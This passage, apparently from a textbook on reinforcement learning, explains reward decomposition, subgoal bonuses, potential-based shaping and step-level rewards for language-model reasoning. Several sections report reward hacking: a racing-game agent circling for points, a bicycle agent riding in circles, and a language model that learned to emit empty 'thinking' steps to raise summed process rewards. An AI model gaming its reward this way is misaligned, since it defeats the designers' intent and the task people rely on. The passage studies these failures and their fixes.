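In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues tested the first of these advantages on a small grid, where an agent had to collect five fruits placed among ten possible spots. Their method gives a neural network one group of outputs, or *head*, for each spot, and picks the action with the highest sum across the heads. It learned clearly better than a standard deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning, although the two networks differed only in their training signal. The split version improved further when each head received only the agent's position and the fruit at its own spot as input.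 The same restriction made the DQN worse, presumably because it had no separate reward for training each head.

### The robot that waits for ever

The addition rule holds only if all the components' values are learned for the same policy. Separate Q-learners don't meet this condition, because each one updates its values as if the next action will be the best for its own component. The early version of thresholded lexicographic ordering had the same fault.

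Suppose one parcel lies a step to the robot's left and another a step to its right. Taking either one gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each parcel has its own learner.

| Action | Left learner | Right learner | Sum | Best the robot can really get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.8** | 0.9 |

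The left learner values waiting at 0.9 because the robot could go left on the next step, and the right learner values it at 0.9 because the robot could go right. The robot can't do both, but the sum counts both, so the robot waits. On the next step the values are the same, so it waits again.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to swapping two operations. The correct calculation adds up the components and then takes the best action, whereas separate Q-learners take the best action for each component and then add up:

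$$\sum_k \max_{a} Q_k(s, a) \;\geq\; \max_{a} \sum_k Q_k(s, a)$$

The two sides differ whenever the learners disagree about what to do. Laroche and colleagues call a state an *attractor* if this disagreement keeps the agent from moving on. They compare it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but point out that the options don't have to be equally good. With parcels worth 10 and 6, waiting scores $0.9 \times 16 = 14.4$ and the robot still doesn't move. In general, waiting scores higher than moving if the discount factor is greater than the larger reward divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.625 here.

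The agent can also get stuck without a waiting action. In a maze, it may be next to a wall, with one fruit in each of the other three directions, all equally far away. A step towards one fruit takes it further from the other two, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the summed value of that step is about 2.36. Bumping into the wall leaves all three distances unchanged and has a higher summed value, 2.43, so the agent stays where it is.

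A low discount factor prevents the problem, because delay then reduces a reward's value more. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every move can be undone and no reward is negative, a discount factor of at most $1/(|A| - 1)$ rules out attractors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For a robot that can move in four directions, this limit is one third. At that setting, a reward ten steps away shrinks to about 0.00002 of its size, so the robot would almost ignore distant lockers.

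### Evaluating every part under one policy

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had already solved the problem in 2003. In their design, each learner sends its action values to an *arbitrator*, which picks the action with the highest sum. As Russell and Zimdars (2003) explain in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, local Q-learning leads to poor behaviour overall, but the joint policy is optimal if each learner uses Sarsa. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes, instead of the best one. For component $k$, the update is

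$$Q_k(s, a) \leftarrow Q_k(s, a) + \alpha \left( r_k + \gamma\, Q_k(s', a^{\star}) - Q_k(s, a) \right), \qquad a^{\star} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a')$$

The same action $a^{\star}$ appears in every learner's update, so no learner can count on a future that the others won't allow.

We can apply this to the waiting robot, starting from the values in the table with a learning rate of 1. The arbitrator's next action is to wait, so each learner's value for waiting becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the sum falls from 1.8 to 1.62. After six updates the sum is about 0.96, which is less than 1, so the arbitrator switches to a parcel, say the left one. The next update gives waiting a value of 0.9 from the left learner and 0 from the right. The sum is now 0.9, which is correct, and the robot takes the parcel.

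The arbitrator needs each learner's values for all the actions, not just its highest-valued action. Suppose the main road, the canal path and the back lanes are worth 10, 9 and 2 in parcels and −10, −1 and 0 in collisions. The parcel learner would recommend the main road and the collision learner the back lanes. The canal path is best, since the sums are 0, 8 and 2, but the arbitrator couldn't work that out from the two recommendations alone.

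Laroche and colleagues show that if every learner observes the full state, these updates add up exactly to ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. But splitting saves nothing in that case. If the learner for one locker observes only the robot's position and that locker, it has no information about a parcel elsewhere that is about to make the robot turn away. The joint policy is then unpredictable from that learner's observations, and its value estimates may never stabilize.

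Laroche and colleagues measured how much this matters in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man*. The agent collects fruits worth 1 point each in a small maze and loses 10 points when it touches either of two randomly moving ghosts. The full game has about $10^{28}$ states. A fruit's learner has only 76 states because it uses just the agent's position, and a ghost's learner has 5,776 because it uses the positions of both the agent and the ghost. A perfect score averages 37.5, and two deep Q-networks levelled off near 20.

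The split agents did much better, except for the separate Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.9, which had attractors and did very badly. Separate Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.4 scored highest. Learners trained under the joint policy with a discount factor of 0.9 came close to that score. They lost a little near the ghosts because each ghost's learner had no information about the fruits, so it couldn't predict where the agent would go next and was too cautious.

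The low discount factor worked well here because heading for the nearest fruit is a decent strategy. It stopped working when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to each learner's reward. With a discount factor of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away adds only about 0.0001 to the estimated value, which is too little to distinguish from the noise. With 0.9, it adds about 0.35. The joint-policy learners did better in this noisy setting, even with ten times as much noise.

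Another fix, which takes less computation, is to evaluate every component under a policy that picks actions at random. Because this policy is fixed, the component values add up exactly to its value for the full reward. In the waiting example, the sum for waiting is about 0.86 and the robot takes a parcel. But values based on random behaviour are unreliable for long plans, and they overstate danger, since an agent moving at random next to a ghost may well step into it.

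### Ms. Pac-Man in about 1,800 pieces

Van Seijen and colleagues used random-policy values for their main test, the Atari version of *Ms. Pac-Man*. The player eats pellets in a maze and loses a life on touching a ghost. Eating a power pellet turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them instead.

The program first extracts the position of every object from the screen. As the agent moves around, the program creates a small learner for each location the agent reaches, with a pseudo-reward for getting there. It creates nearly 1,800 learners across the game's four maps. Each covers about $10^3$ states, compared with about $10^{77}$ for the whole screen, so it can use a simple table instead of a neural network.

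To choose a move, the program finds the learner for each object's current location and multiplies that learner's values by a number for that kind of object, such as 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. It then adds up the results. When a ghost moves, the program uses the learner for its new location at the next step.

| Player | Usual start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
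| van Seijen and colleagues' agent | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, a standard deep-learning method, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C barely improved when it was given the objects' locations (last row), so the advantage must come from something else in the design.

The split alone doesn't explain the *Ms. Pac-Man* result. The researchers chose the components and their multipliers by hand, including a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost that the game itself doesn't have. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost values overwhelmed the pellet values and the agent struggled to finish the level. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the combined value of everything edible to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost multiplier to −10. They also added two heads to encourage exploration, and without either of them the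 agent did very badly. The parts therefore no longer add up to the game's score. The fruit experiment is better evidence for splitting itself, while the *Ms. Pac-Man* result shows how much hand-made knowledge a split design can include.

Van Seijen and colleagues also report a score of 999,990, the highest the game can display. To reach it, they added a head that recorded any sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, and replayed it when the same level came up again. The replay works because the same moves from the usual start always produce the same game. They acknowledge that this exploits a weakness in how researchers evaluate the game, and it has little to do with decomposition.

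### Separate channels for large, small and negative rewards

A designer can split a reward by its sign or size without knowing anything about the task. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) give a general method for this in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of *channels*, $r = \sum_j \lambda_j r^{(j)}$, and store each channel's values in transformed units.

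For rewards from 0 to 100, they suggest one channel for rewards up to 1, one for rewards up to 10 and one for the rest, with weights of 1, 10 and 100. A north parcel worth 10 then appears as 1 in the second channel, and an urgent parcel worth 100 appears as 1 in the third. Every learner works with numbers between 0 and 1. But the weights also multiply errors, so an error of 0.05 in the third channel changes the total by 5, nearly as much as a south parcel is worth.

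For example, a channel might store the logarithm of its values. This makes small values easier to tell apart, because 1 and 2 are then as far apart as 50 and 100. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so negative rewards need a separate channel, which holds their absolute values and has a weight of −1.

The transformation distorts averages when outcomes are random. If an action leads to 1 or 100 with equal probability, its average is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10. Fatemi and Tavakoli avoid this by averaging outcomes in ordinary units before applying the transformation, and they prove that the method then converges. All channels update towards the same joint action, as in Q-decomposition, which avoids the problem of robots waiting.

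They warn that a channel's value is meaningful only when the program recombines the channels. This limits what an engineer can learn from a single channel. While the joint policy is still changing, the north component does not reliably forecast anything. Once the policy has settled, and if the estimates are accurate, the component is the reward the robot will collect from north parcels under that policy, not the reward it could collect by pursuing only north parcels.

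### Finding the parts automatically

In all of these methods, a person chooses the parts. A program could choose them instead, but almost any split, even a useless one, adds up to the original reward. For example, the program could give each of two learners half of every reward, or give one learner all of it and the other none.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for parts that an agent can collect one at a time. Let $U_i^{\pi_j}$ be the return on component $i$ under the policy that is best for component $j$. In its basic form, their program searches for the split with the highest

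$$J = \sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}$$

averaged over starting states. The first sum is high if each policy collects a lot of its own component, and the second is low if it collects little of the others.

In the ten-step shift, the robot can deliver ten parcels in the north or ten in the south, and each parcel counts as 1. If the components are north parcels and south parcels, each policy collects 10 of its own component and none of the other, so $J = 20$. If each component is half the reward for every parcel, each policy collects 5 of its own and 5 of the other, so $J = 0$. If one component contains all the reward, $J$ is at most 10.

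Grimm and Singh tried this on a grid with a reward in each corner. With two components, the program divided the grid into halves, and with four it gave each corner its own component. Early in training, a component sometimes lost all its reward, which left its policy with nothing to learn from, so the component stayed empty. They made this less common by giving extra weight to the weakest component. They also ran the program four times and kept the best split.

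The program has to restart repeatedly from the same state to measure how much reward each policy would collect, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real street. It also gives each component a share between 0 and 1 of the reward at each state, so it can't separate a benefit from its cost. If a delivery earns 10 and costs 1 in electricity, the program receives a reward of 9 and might split it into 6 and 3, but it can never recover the 10 and the −1. The method suits rewards that lie in different places.

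Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for restarts. For each channel, their network predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. It then combines these predictions into one for the total return, the only prediction that can be compared with experience. For example, if two channels each predict 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. An extra term in the training objective favours channels whose preferred actions lead to different distributions of total return.

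That calculation treats the channels as independent, but they usually aren't. For example, a shift with ten north parcels has no south parcels. Lin and colleagues still found that assuming independence worked much better than modelling the dependence, probably because it needs less data.

They compared their method with Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, on six Atari games chosen for having several sources of reward. With two or three channels and no increase in network size, their method learned faster than Rainbow, though they ran each version only three times. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, one channel came to track the rescues and the oxygen supply, and the other tracked the shooting. When the researchers used only the shooting channel to control the submarine, it soon ran out of oxygen. People assigned these labels after watching the trained agent, and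 the method does not guarantee that every game will produce parts that people can name.

### One learner for each bodily need

Splitting may also help an agent explore. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared simulated agents that had to keep several bodily needs near their target levels. Some agents had one learner, or module, per need, and others had a single learner for all of them. They report that the modular agents explored without being programmed to, and coped better when the environment changed and as the number of needs grew. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), says the results suggest that modular designs are more efficient in complex environments.

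Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues describe one such comparison in detail in an earlier, shorter paper, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022). They placed a different resource in each corner of a grid. The agent had four internal levels that fell a little at every step, and it could raise each one only by going to the corner with the matching resource. The modular agent had four deep Q-networks, one per level, and chose the action with the highest total value across the four networks.

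The single learner needed a long initial period of random moves to do well, but the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's behavior helps the others explore, because when the thirst module takes the agent to water, the hunger module gets experience of places it would not have led the agent to. Halfway through some runs, they fixed one of the four levels far above any value the agents had encountered. The single learner then lost control of the other three levels, while the modular agent kept them steady.

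Both agents in the comparison saw the same inputs, had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and used the same learning rate, memory and discount factor. The researchers chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single learner best. That value also suits separate Q-learners, because with it the robot between two parcels would score no more for waiting than for taking one.

The comparison doesn't control for the reward. If $d_i$ is the distance of level $i$ from its target, each module was rewarded for reducing $d_i^2$, but the single learner was rewarded for reducing

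$$D = \sqrt{d_1^4 + d_2^4 + d_3^4 + d_4^4}$$

which is not the sum of the modules' quantities. Suppose one level is 4 away from its target, another is 1 away and the rest are on target. Bringing the second level to its target earns its module 1, but earns the single learner only 0.03, because the larger shortfall dominates the formula.

This could explain the result with the fixed level, which the researchers held 15 above its target. If they left that level in the formula, the single learner earned about 0.03 for bringing another level from 2 away from its target to 1 away, compared with 3 when everything else was on target. The module for the level being corrected earned 3 in both cases. The single learner may therefore have lost control because its reward for the other needs had almost vanished, not because it was a single learner. Training it on the sum of the modules' rewards would separate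 the two explanations.

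## Bonuses for reaching subgoals

A subgoal bonus adds to the total reward, unlike splitting the reward into components. Designers usually add one because the task's own reward is *sparse*, or 0 at almost every step. Q-learning learns nothing until the robot makes its first delivery, because every estimate starts at 0 and every update leaves it there. A robot moving at random finds the key much sooner than it makes a delivery, so a bonus for the key lets the program start learning earlier.

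### How a bonus saves computation

Bonuses also help a program that has a complete map and only needs to calculate a route. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) measured how much computation bonuses save in *value iteration*, a planning method that sets all state values to 0 and then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. After the first sweep through the states, only those one step from the reward have a positive value. After the second, those two steps away do too.

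Zhai and colleagues give the example of a small maze whose exit is eight steps from the start. The program needs eight sweeps before the start has a positive value and the agent can choose the right direction. When they place two rewarded checkpoints on the only route, values spread backwards from each checkpoint as well as from the exit. After three sweeps, the agent can follow these values from one checkpoint to the next and then out.

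In general, subgoal bonuses reduce the number of sweeps from the length of the whole route to the length of its longest stretch without a reward. If a delivery takes 12 steps and the robot picks up the key on the sixth, a bonus for the key reduces the number from 12 to 6.

The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that every route passes the same checkpoints in the same order, and that the agent can pass each checkpoint only once per episode. Under these conditions, the agent still takes the shortest path. If different routes pass different checkpoints, it may take a longer one. Suppose a direct road reaches a north locker in four steps, while a canal path takes six steps and has one-time bonuses of 2 on the second and fourth steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the road is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ and the canal path about 9.16, so the robot takes the canal path.

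Zhai and colleagues also trained a Q-learning agent on a small version of Pac-Man. The agent wins by eating every pellet before a ghost catches it. It received 10 for winning and −10 for losing, and the researchers varied the other rewards. The table shows how often it won.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
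| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The pellet bonus made a large difference early in training and almost none by the end. The survival reward, however, did lasting harm to the agent's performance. The agent could collect it at every step but could eat each pellet only once, so it concentrated on dodging the ghost, neglected the pellets and usually got caught in the end.

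### Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly

The best-known case of a repeatable bonus is the bicycle-riding agent that learned to go in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the agent learn to balance and to ride to a goal at the same time. In a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they explain that they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent therefore gained reward on every lap as it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

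In Klassen's example, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 in total and a move back gives −1, so the pair gives 1. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent that keeps moving back and forth will eventually collect more reward than one that goes to the goal.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

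The boat's points were the game's own score, which the researchers had used as the task reward, and nobody had added a bonus to help it learn. The researchers would have needed a different measure of success, whereas the bicycle's designers had already specified their goal and needed only a better way to encourage progress towards it.

The robot that kept taking the key and hanging it back was caught in a loop of the same kind, and a bonus for returning to the depot can create another. Suppose the robot starts in the depot with a small parcel worth 5. One step takes it into the street and a second takes it to the locker, where the delivery ends the shift. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. The designer wants the robot to come back for parcels on other days, and adds a bonus of 1 for each entry to the depot. The robot can now step into the street and back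 again, earning 1 on every second step:

$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.74$$

This is more than 4.5, so the best policy is to go in and out of the depot forever. More training doesn't help, because the loop has the higher return. A smaller bonus would help here, but the designer would have to know the values of both policies to choose it safely.

### Potential-based shaping

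Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the following reward to each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor must be the one the agent uses. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns something, and moving back costs something. In the depot example, let the depot have a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering the depot now earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, and leaving it costs 1. The loop is worth

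$$-1 + 0.81 - 0.81 + 0.9^4 - 0.9^4 + \dots = -1$$

and delivering the parcel is worth $-1 + 4.5 = 3.5$. Delivering is therefore 4.5 better than looping, exactly as it was before the designer added anything.

To see why this always works, add up the shaped rewards over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Arriving at a state at time $t$ adds $\gamma^t \Phi(s_t)$ to the return, and leaving it again subtracts the same amount. All the potentials cancel except the first and the last:

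$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left( r_t + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A sum that collapses in this way is called a *telescoping sum*. If the episode never ends, the term with $\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as long as the discount factor is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The return then differs from the original return only by $\Phi(s_0)$. Since the robot can't change where it starts, this difference doesn't affect which policy is best.

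The same subtraction applies to every policy, so Klassen points out that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. The shaped reward keeps all policies in their original order, which also satisfies the stricter test that Skalse and Abate set for rewards.

We can also fix the key bonus with a potential. Suppose the potential is 2 in every state where the robot has the key and 0 in every other state. The robot earns 1.8 for taking the key and loses 2 if it hangs the key back up one step later. Discounted to the moment the robot takes the key, that loss is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the cycle now earns nothing. The robot also loses 0.2 for each step it carries the key, and 2 when it delivers. It still gets an immediate signal that taking the key was a good move, though these later losses may seem an odd way to encourage deliveries.

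The potential can also count several subgoals. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. Its potential estimated the remaining travel cost as

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps needed to go directly to the goal. If $t$ is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This requires the state to record which flags the agent has.

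Potential-based shaping would not have stopped the boat from circling the lagoon. It preserves the optimal policy for the original reward, and under the game's scoring, circling earned more points than finishing the race.

### Where the guarantee applies

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if a shaping reward does not come from a potential, then for some task reward and some environment with the same states and actions, no policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is optimal without it. Potential-based shaping rewards are therefore the only kind a designer can safely add while knowing nothing about the environment or the task reward.

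Other bonuses do not always do harm. The pellet bonus in Pac-Man was a plain reward of 1 or 10, and the agent that received it won nearly every game by the end of training. Under the theorem, such a bonus would fail in some environment, but a designer who knows their own environment well may be able to rule out failure there.

A partial map may not be enough, though. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers a designer who knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each move is. Suppose that whenever two different states can come next, different actions can lead to them. Potential-based shaping (with bounded potentials) is then still the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies for every task reward and every set of probabilities that fits the map. Such a street map would therefore not make a plain depot bonus safe for every task.

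The guarantee also depends on what happens when an episode ends. In a finite episode, the term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return, and its size depends on where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent in a state with a potential of 0 receives $1000\gamma$ for moving to the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for moving to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to finish in the first state even though the second has the higher task reward.

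Grześ solves this by setting the potential of the last state in every episode to 0. This matters even if the task has no natural end and the program stops after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the robot's shift lasts two steps and the depot has a potential of 10. Without this change, stepping out and back in is worth $-10 + 8.1 = -1.9$, while delivering the parcel is worth $-10 + 4.5 = -5.5$, so the robot stays near the depot. If the last state's potential is set to 0, stepping out and back in is worth $-10$, and delivering is again 4.5 better. The depot can keep its potential of 10 in episodes that don't end there.

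An earlier proposal was to cancel the shaping reward on the final step instead. Grześ explains that this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end may also have different potentials.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may not know good potentials in advance, and may want the program to improve them as it learns. Some researchers believed that the potentials had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that they don't. The program has to use each state's potential at the time the agent is there:

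$$F = \gamma \Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here $t$ is the time the agent arrives in $s$, and $t'$ the time it arrives in $s'$. The sum still telescopes, because the program adds and subtracts the same number for each visit. Devlin and Kudenko also demonstrated the method with random potentials that never converged.

The order of the calculations matters. Suppose the depot's potential is 1 when the robot enters, and the program lowers it to 0.5 before the robot leaves. If the program uses the new potential for the departure, the robot receives 0.9 for entering and loses only 0.5 for leaving on the next step. After discounting, the terms no longer cancel, and the robot gains $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$ from the visit.

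This kind of error can arise in other ways in practical systems. Many agents store past steps and train on them again, so an old reward may contain potentials that the program has since changed. Some also divide rewards by a running measure of their spread, and if that measure changes between arrival and departure, the two terms again fail to match. Bahrpeyma examines when the guarantee still holds with stored experience, reward normalisation and values learned by a neural network. He considers it an open question how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the stability of the agent's learning.

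Potential-based bonuses are attractive for automatic methods because they tolerate poor and changing potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a program trained on images and text, to supply a potential that estimates how close a state is to the goal. The model may misjudge a scene. If the potential is 0 at the end of each episode, these mistakes can misdirect exploration but can't change which policy is best. The potential can also keep improving during training.

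### An unchanged optimum can still be slow to learn

None of these guarantees means that learning will be faster. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note dating from 2003, showed why by comparing two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards from a fixed potential, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with action values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state $s$. If both go through the same steps, their estimates change by exactly the same amounts.

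For example, suppose the depot has a potential of 1, the street has a potential of 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Both learners step from the depot into the street and earn no task reward. The shaped learner's estimate for this action starts at 0 and falls to −0.5, because it receives a shaping reward of −1. The other learner's estimate starts at 1 and, with no shaping reward, moves halfway towards 0, to 0.5. Both estimates have fallen by 0.5 and are still 1 apart.

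The gap is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best. If the learners choose actions using only the differences between estimates, as almost all standard methods do, both are equally likely to choose any given action. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of action values might as well initialize the table with the potentials and leave the learning algorithm alone. Shaping may still be useful when there are too many states for a table. It also differs from initialization if the potentials change during learning, since, as Devlin and Kudenko showed, initial values can't reflect later changes.

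A potential is a set of initial guesses about value, and bad guesses can slow learning. Suppose a robot has to reach a locker across a canal, the only bridge is far away, and the designer bases the potential on straight-line distance to the locker. The states on the near bank get high potentials, although the robot can't cross there. It has to try the actions on the bank repeatedly before their estimated values fall far enough for it to leave. The best policy still uses the bridge, but the robot might have found that policy sooner without the potential.

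Guesses that are too low can be just as bad. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial values are below the true ones, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but it grows only polynomially if the values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. High initial values push an agent to explore, because a result worse than expected lowers the estimate for the action just tried and makes the untried actions look better.

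Even perfect potentials can be hard to use. If the potential of each state is its true optimal value, every best action has a shaped value of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on a 25-by-25 grid and found that learning speed depended on the agent's initial estimates of these values. If all the estimates start at 0, trying the best action leaves its estimate unchanged, so the agent can't recognise it until it has tried the others and found them worse. If they start slightly below 0, the estimate for the best action rises above the rest as soon as the agent tries it.

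*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) reports a similar finding about agents that usually take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes choose at random. Potential-based shaping has no direct effect on these agents' efficiency, which depends on how optimistic the initial values are relative to the potentials. Other researchers proved that some forms of shaping do speed up agents that learn a model of their environment.

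When several agents learn together, shaping can also affect their final behaviour. Two robots that meet on a narrow pavement can both keep left or both keep right. Each arrangement is a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither robot gains by switching alone. Devlin and Kudenko explain that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria but can change which one the agents reach, because it changes how they explore.

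### Rewarding each step of a language model's reasoning

Rewards are also sparse when language models are trained to solve math problems. A model may write several pages of reasoning before giving an answer, and a program that checks only the answer gives a single reward at the end. If the answer is wrong, this *outcome reward* doesn't show where the mistake was. A model that almost never answers correctly receives the same reward on nearly every attempt, so it has little to learn from.

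A *process reward model* is a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. The state is the problem together with the text so far, and an action adds the next piece of text. A good step gets a high score even if a later step makes the answer wrong, just as the robot gets its bonus for the key whether or not it completes the delivery.

Standard training adds the step scores together, which creates the same problem as the survival reward in Pac-Man. If most scores are positive, writing more steps increases the total. A complete and correct solution with three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 would total 2.6, while ten vague remarks about how to approach the problem, scored 0.5 each, would total 5.

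*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a version of this in a training run. The process reward model gave high scores to steps in which the language model thought about the problem. With summed rewards, training made those steps more likely, and the language model learned to produce only thinking steps without solving anything.

*Stop Summation* proposes using the lowest score among the current and future steps instead of the sum of their scores. In the example above, the correct solution is then worth 0.8 and the ten remarks 0.5, no matter how many more the model writes. To do this with an ordinary learning algorithm, which adds up rewards, the program first transforms the scores so that, in the limit, only the lowest one counts. In the training example, this method lowered the probability of every step, and that of the first incorrect step the most. It also keeps values in the same range as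 the scores, while sums grow with the number of steps and can make training unstable.

The minimum changes the language model's objective, so it does not have the guarantee that potentials provide. A response with a single thinking step scored at 0.95 gets a higher reward than the correct solution at 0.8. The designer needs some other reward, such as a check of the final answer, to discourage stopping early.

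*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) rewards each step for progress, measured as the change in the probability that a *prover* will reach the correct answer. The prover is a separate policy that takes over and finishes the solution. If it succeeds 20 per cent of the time from the problem alone and 50 per cent of the time after the first step, that step receives a reward of 0.3. A next step that leaves the probability at 50 per cent receives 0, and a mistake that lowers it to 30 per cent receives −0.2.

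The choice of prover matters because a very strong prover can recover from almost any mistake, while a very weak one fails whatever the step was. In both cases the step hardly changes the probability of success, so the scores are uninformative. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend a prover that differs from the model being trained but is still more likely to succeed after that model's good steps than after its bad ones.

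These progress scores are closely related to potential-based shaping. If the potential of a piece of text is the prover's probability of success, and there is no discounting, each score is the difference between two potentials. If the first estimate is 0.2 and the program replaces the last one with the result of checking the answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), the scores for a whole solution add up to 0.8 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. The steps in between don't affect these totals, so padding can't increase them. A correct answer has a final potential of 1 rather than the usual 0, but this rewards correct answers, which is what the designer wants anyway.

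That argument still works if the intermediate estimates are inaccurate, provided that each one depends only on the problem and the text so far, and that the program uses the same estimate for the end of one step and the start of the next. It fails if the program trains a model to predict progress directly and the predictions don't add up consistently. Even a slightly positive prediction for an empty remark would make padding worthwhile again.

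DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 but decided against them for several reasons given in its 2025 report. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. DeepSeek also expected the language model to exploit any learned scorer, and retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training. The company considered process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers or guiding a search, but found their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

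Rewarding differences between potentials removes the incentive to pad a solution with extra steps, and using the minimum step score stops the total from growing with every added step. With either method, it is still just as hard to tell where a step begins or whether an unfamiliar argument is sound, and a second model or a prover still has to run on every solution.

The theory of changing potentials offers only limited help if the scorer is retrained alongside the language model. Devlin and Kudenko's result guarantees that the best policy stays the same when the scores are true potential differences. But developers stop training long before a language model reaches its best policy, so they also need to know how the changing scores affect learning before then. Bahrpeyma still listed this relationship between adaptation and stability as unresolved in August 2026. Step-level rewards can help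 most on problems where the model rarely reaches a correct answer, because an outcome reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. A prover that also almost always fails on those problems would not help.

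## Subgoals as tasks with their own rewards

The designer can give the bonus for the key as a pseudo-reward to a separate learner that only fetches the key, instead of adding the bonus to the task's return. The learner that decides when to fetch the key receives rewards only for parcels, so it no longer earns reward by repeatedly hanging the key up and taking it again. Researchers call this kind of arrangement *hierarchical reinforcement learning*.

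### Skills with a beginning and an end

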